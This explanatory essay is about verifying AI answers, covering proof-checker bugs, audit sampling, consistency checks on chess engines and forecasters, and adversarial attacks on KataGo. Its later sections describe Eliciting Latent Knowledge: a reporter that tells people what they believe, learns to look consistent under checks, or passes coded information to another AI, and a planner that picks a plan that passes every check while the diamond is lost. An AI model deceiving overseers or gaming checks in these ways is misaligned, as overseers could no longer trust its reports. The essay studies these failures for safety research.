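The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The kernel accepted the proof because of a missing check (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

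A second checker, nanoda, also accepted the false result, because Kumar had used a week-old version with a different bug. A third, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the design. So independent checkers can agree on a false result by coincidence or because they share origins, much as language models do. Unlike with language models, programmers could find and repair the faults, and Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of the formal report.

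Lean now includes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A Rust version guards against faults in the software used to build the original. In November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

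The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person writes the statement in one file, the model supplies the proof in another, and the tool checks that the statements in the two files match exactly and that several kernels accept the proof. This prevents the model from proving a different statement without anyone noticing. However, the person can still write the wrong statement, and that is now the most likely way for a consistent error to survive.

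### Auditing a sample of passing answers

Most answers have no formal proof, and looking up outside evidence for every one would leave no reason to use the model. An audit checks a random sample of the passing answers against such evidence and uses the results to estimate the error rate among all passing answers.

If 300 answers contain no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%. When the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1% this is 4.9%, just under the 5% threshold, and at higher rates it is smaller. In general, the upper limit after *n* answers without an error is close to 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

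| Answers checked | Errors found | Upper limit on the residual error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every wrong answer. If they notice only half of them, finding no errors in 300 answers is compatible with an error rate of 2%. If they share the model's misconception, as specialists did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they will find no errors however many answers they check.

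The estimate also applies only to questions like those in the sample. Suppose passing answers about school science are wrong 0.1% of the time and those about tax law 10% of the time, and tax law makes up 2% of the questions. The overall error rate is about 0.3%. A sample of 300 would include about six tax questions and have a 41% chance of containing no errors. If tax law later makes up half of users' questions, the error rate rises to about 5%, even though the model and the checks haven't changed and the audit's estimate was below 1%.

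To avoid this, an auditor can sample each subject separately, but a limit of 1% for each of ten subjects takes 3,000 marked answers. The auditor also has to repeat the audit for each new version of the model, and for an old version once enough of its facts are out of date.

Finally, auditors have to decide how to count answers they can't mark. Suppose they confirm that 280 of the 300 answers are correct and can't settle the other 20. If they leave those out, they report an upper limit of about 1.1% on the error rate, but if all 20 are wrong, the sample's error rate is 6.7%. The answers nobody can mark are likely to be the hardest ones, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

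## Blind spots in models more capable than their checkers

Sometimes auditors can't grade an answer because the model is better at the subject than they are. Fluri and colleagues designed their consistency checks for this situation, proposing that people who can't judge a single answer can often still judge whether several answers fit together. For example, a novice can't tell whether a chess engine is right to give White a 70% chance of winning, but can see that the estimate shouldn't change when White plays its only legal move.

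### Chess, forecasts and bail

The chess experiment ran four checks on Leela Chess Zero, which had enough search to play at a superhuman level. The researchers rotated and mirrored boards without pawns, played the only legal move in positions that had just one, played the move Leela recommended, and swapped the two sides' positions. None of these changes should alter Leela's score by much. The table gives the share of positions in which the score changed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 to 1.

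| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn or mirror the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, which fell to 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which keeps changing positions to make the scores disagree more, found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. The number of contradictions found therefore depends on how thoroughly the tester looks for them as well as on how good the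 engine is.

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and counted those scoring above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording must not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
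| Some quantities can only move one way, such as the 100-metre record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row is not comparable with the others because its measure is the square root of the difference between the two sides. A difference of just over 0.04 therefore counts as strong.

GPT-4 was more consistent than its predecessor, but improving one kind of consistency did not improve the rest. Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together reduced strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%. However, violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule didn't change significantly.

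In the bail experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to release 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. For each suspect, the researchers wrote ten variants with a better or worse record, changing nothing else. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. The researchers attribute the low rate of inconsistency to the small number of facts in each case, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. But a simple rule can be consistent and still be bad law, since a model that denied bail to everybody would have passed all of these checks.

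### Consistency and accuracy in forecasting

Forecasting is useful for studying this problem because nobody can mark a forecast until the outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten rules. They measured a violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee if the forecasts were prices. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone who bets against both at those prices is sure to profit.

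They then compared these measures with the forecasters' Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

How well a check predicted accuracy depended on the rule. For the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B), the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate. One reason may be that a forecaster can satisfy some rules without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks but fails the conditional one, because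 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. The high correlations also partly reflect the choice of models, since the better models tended to be both more consistent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted a small OpenAI model's forecasts to satisfy a chosen consistency rule. The adjusted forecasts broke that rule less often, but they did not reliably do better on other rules or get closer to the outcomes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions from the news, rewarding accuracy and well-judged confidence but not consistency. Its consistency violations still fell by 44% on the betting measure and 19% on a second measure.

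Newer models do very well on some of these rules. Most of the language models tested in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had excellent scores on two simple checks of related outcomes of one event, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. But models still contradict themselves when asked the questions separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, which could search the news, about events it could not have read about in training. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have totaled 100%, but the average squared error in the total was 0.047, so they typically missed by roughly 20 percentage points.

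Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of removing the contradictions.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Cut in violations where forecasts must add up to 100% | Cut in violations where one event implies another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to revise related forecasts, using the reasoning behind them | 9.3% better | 86% | 83% |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | 6.6% better | 42% | 53% |
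| Move the forecasts to a consistent set of numbers | 2.8% better | 100% | 100% |
| Use a language model without special training | 4.0% worse | 100% | 100% |

The last method produced forecasts that broke none of the rules but were less accurate than the inconsistent ones they replaced. The first method improved most, and much of its gain came from the reasoning. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The method's training also used the real outcomes of earlier questions, which are anchors. The results support using contradictions to find forecasts that need more thought, but a forecaster can remove every contradiction without learning anything about the event.

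### What a contradiction proves, and what silence proves

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, provided the rule really applies. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe a study by Méndez and others in which Stockfish, another superhuman engine, broke rules like those Leela broke. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced this when Stockfish looked ten half-moves ahead, but found that the engine became much more consistent with deeper search and positions from real games. They conclude that such testing is not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish. Different scores for two equivalent boards may only mean that the engine has not searched for long enough.

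Finding no contradiction is weaker evidence than finding one, because it suggests the answers are true only to the extent that wrong answers tend to contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues don't claim that they do. They list false negatives among the limitations of their method and write that future models should not be "absolutely trusted" just because they pass simple consistency checks.

Testers have no answer key for questions beyond their own ability, so they can't measure how often wrong answers to those questions pass related-question checks. Chess is a partial exception, because a strong engine can supply the key for weaker players. Hu and colleagues used Stockfish to test six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On four kinds of change to the input, such as mirroring the board or describing the position in words, the more consistent models were also more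 accurate, except that the top two swapped places between the two rankings. Mancoridis and Hitzig found the reverse for medical mistakes, though both studies compare different models rather than the passing and failing answers of one model.

Hu and colleagues also show how easily a tester can mistake missing answers for agreement. When the board was turned through 180 degrees, no model gave the original and turned positions scores within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs. Many models wrongly called the turned position illegal and gave no score. An average over only the pairs with two ordinary scores would include as few as 32 of the 500 and hide most of the failures.

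### The rings that Go programs misjudged

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a public program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo misjudges large groups that form a ring. In the games they studied, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the opponent captured the ring.

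Wang and colleagues found this weakness by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the new program. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the new program's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

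The related-question checks that worked on Leela probably would not have found this error. A ring is still a ring when the board is rotated or mirrored, so KataGo should misjudge every version alike. Following KataGo's own recommended moves would probably not help either, because it would be choosing for both sides and would be unlikely to attack a ring it rates as safe. More search did help, since it amounts to asking about consequences. The adversary won every game against KataGo without search and 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. But the same network that misjudges the ring also guides the search, so the search may reach the fatal moves late.

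A better test is to ask KataGo about two boards that differ by one stone, which breaks the ring on one of them. Wang and colleagues built such a pair to study KataGo's activations, and found that the network processed the two boards quite differently from a certain layer onwards. If a tester knows that the group is lost on both boards, and KataGo considers it safe on one and lost on the other, the tester has found the error. But the tester must already suspect that the shape matters, and people have no reason to, because rings aren't especially hard for them. A tester who tried changes at random would still need to know which single stones leave a group's fate unchanged, which generally takes skill at Go.

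Comparing programs might not have exposed the weakness either, because players have used the same strategy to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other separately built programs. People found the weakness because the rules of Go determine who has won, regardless of what the programs estimate, and because somebody trained an opponent to look for ways to make a program lose.

After the discovery, KataGo's developers began 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games. With further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the repaired KataGo, again by capturing rings.

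Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- studying more positions of this kind,
- alternating nine times between training an attacker and training a defender,
- replacing the network with one of a different design.

New adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring that look much the same to a human player. A tester who replayed the old attacks against a repaired program would have concluded that the fault was gone. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, since the network's design was not the cause. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so it may never learn that the ring is in danger.

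### The reporter problem

Unlike KataGo's network, which misjudged the ring, a model could represent the facts correctly and still give people false answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, describes such a case. An AI system controls a vault that contains a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose forecast video looks good. A plan might result in the diamond being stolen while the camera shows a picture of it. To forecast that video, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so people would like to ask it what really happened.

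They therefore train a reporter, an added part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They can train it only on cases that people understand, where at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal state into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, as in this invented robbery.

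| Question | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | No | Yes |
| Has somebody tampered with the camera? | Yes | No |
| Would a guard who walked in find the diamond? | No | Yes |
| Did the plan protect the diamond? | No | Yes |

The human simulator's answers agree with each other and with everything the viewer can see, because they describe one possible world, the one the viewer believes in. Related questions about this robbery can't expose the error unless they bring in something the viewer doesn't know. The human simulator would also repeat any error that people share, such as the belief in the Exponential Time Hypothesis before its refutation in October 2026. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

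Christiano and colleagues consider consistency checks across many situations as a remedy. If two robberies are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator reports tampering in that one and denies it in the other, which should make a tester suspicious. Their counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. They think such a cheating strategy probably exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, and in practice people also rely on a preference for simple explanations when several fit. Cheating may also need less computation than honest translation if the predictor's model of the world is far more complex than a person's. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and leave open the possibility that, under some check, honest translation would need less computation than cheating.

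Many researchers have proposed other solutions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals, and gives a counterexample to each main type.

One family of checks penalises abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. For example, a thief might put up a false screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. An honest reporter's answers would hardly change from one attempt to the next, but the human simulator's would switch suddenly from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores facts as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes the stored sentence but greatly changes what it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly too.

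Another family rewards a reporter whose answers help a second AI, and uses consistency rules to stop the reporter from inventing answers. But the rules don't constrain answers about matters that people can't check and that no other answer depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The reporter could choose those answers freely and use them to pass information to the second AI in code.

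These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. The Alignment Research Center rejects a method if it can describe a plausible case where the method fails, because it wants one that still works for systems much more capable than people. Christiano and colleagues accept that the simplest approach, training on easy questions and hoping that honesty carries over to hard ones, might work in practice. Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that a solution for the worst case exists.

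*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers a more practical reply. During training, the developer uses evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each one is. In use, the developer asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. Training includes no ideal evaluator, so the method relies on the model extending the pattern correctly. The model might instead learn to satisfy a somewhat better-informed person, who would still be wrong about the best-hidden thefts.

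### Two outlooks

On the hopeful view, these problems should ease as models improve. Better models make fewer errors, so a false answer has to fit with more correct ones. Paleka and colleagues expect that it would be difficult to pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent model of the world. The forecaster that became more consistent after training on outcomes supports this view, as does GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 Turbo.

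Testers can also invent new kinds of check, such as the *Martingale Score* (2025), which tests how a model changes its mind. A rational forecaster's next revision should not be predictable from the current forecast, because the forecast should already account for anything that would make it predictable. If a model that leans towards yes usually leans further towards yes after more reasoning, it is entrenching its opinion rather than weighing evidence. The check needs no answer key, but a model that never changes its mind would pass it.

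On the more pessimistic view, developers correct the errors they notice, so the errors that remain are increasingly the ones their checks miss. The repairs to KataGo are a small-scale example, since training removed the attacks that the developers knew about but left variations they had not tried. The rising share of consistent errors in larger models also fits this view. If training rewards answers that people find convincing, it could push a model towards the human simulator.

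The two outlooks can both be right, because the number of errors can fall while a growing share of them passes every check. The number matters more to people who ask a model ordinary questions, and on the evidence so far the hopeful view fits their situation better. Paleka and colleagues have built a set of 900 questions about events up to 2028 and linked them into 3,000 checks. Anyone who records a model's forecasts now can find out in 2028 whether the ones that passed the checks were more accurate than the ones that failed.

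The more pessimistic view fits situations where something searches for the errors, as the adversary did in Go. The vault system also searches, because it compares many plans and picks the one whose predicted video looks best. Suppose one plan in 10,000 loses the diamond but passes every check. A plan picked at random would almost never be of this kind. But if the system compares 100,000 plans, the chance that at least one of them is of this kind is more than 99.99%, and the system will choose it whenever its video looks better than the other plans' videos.
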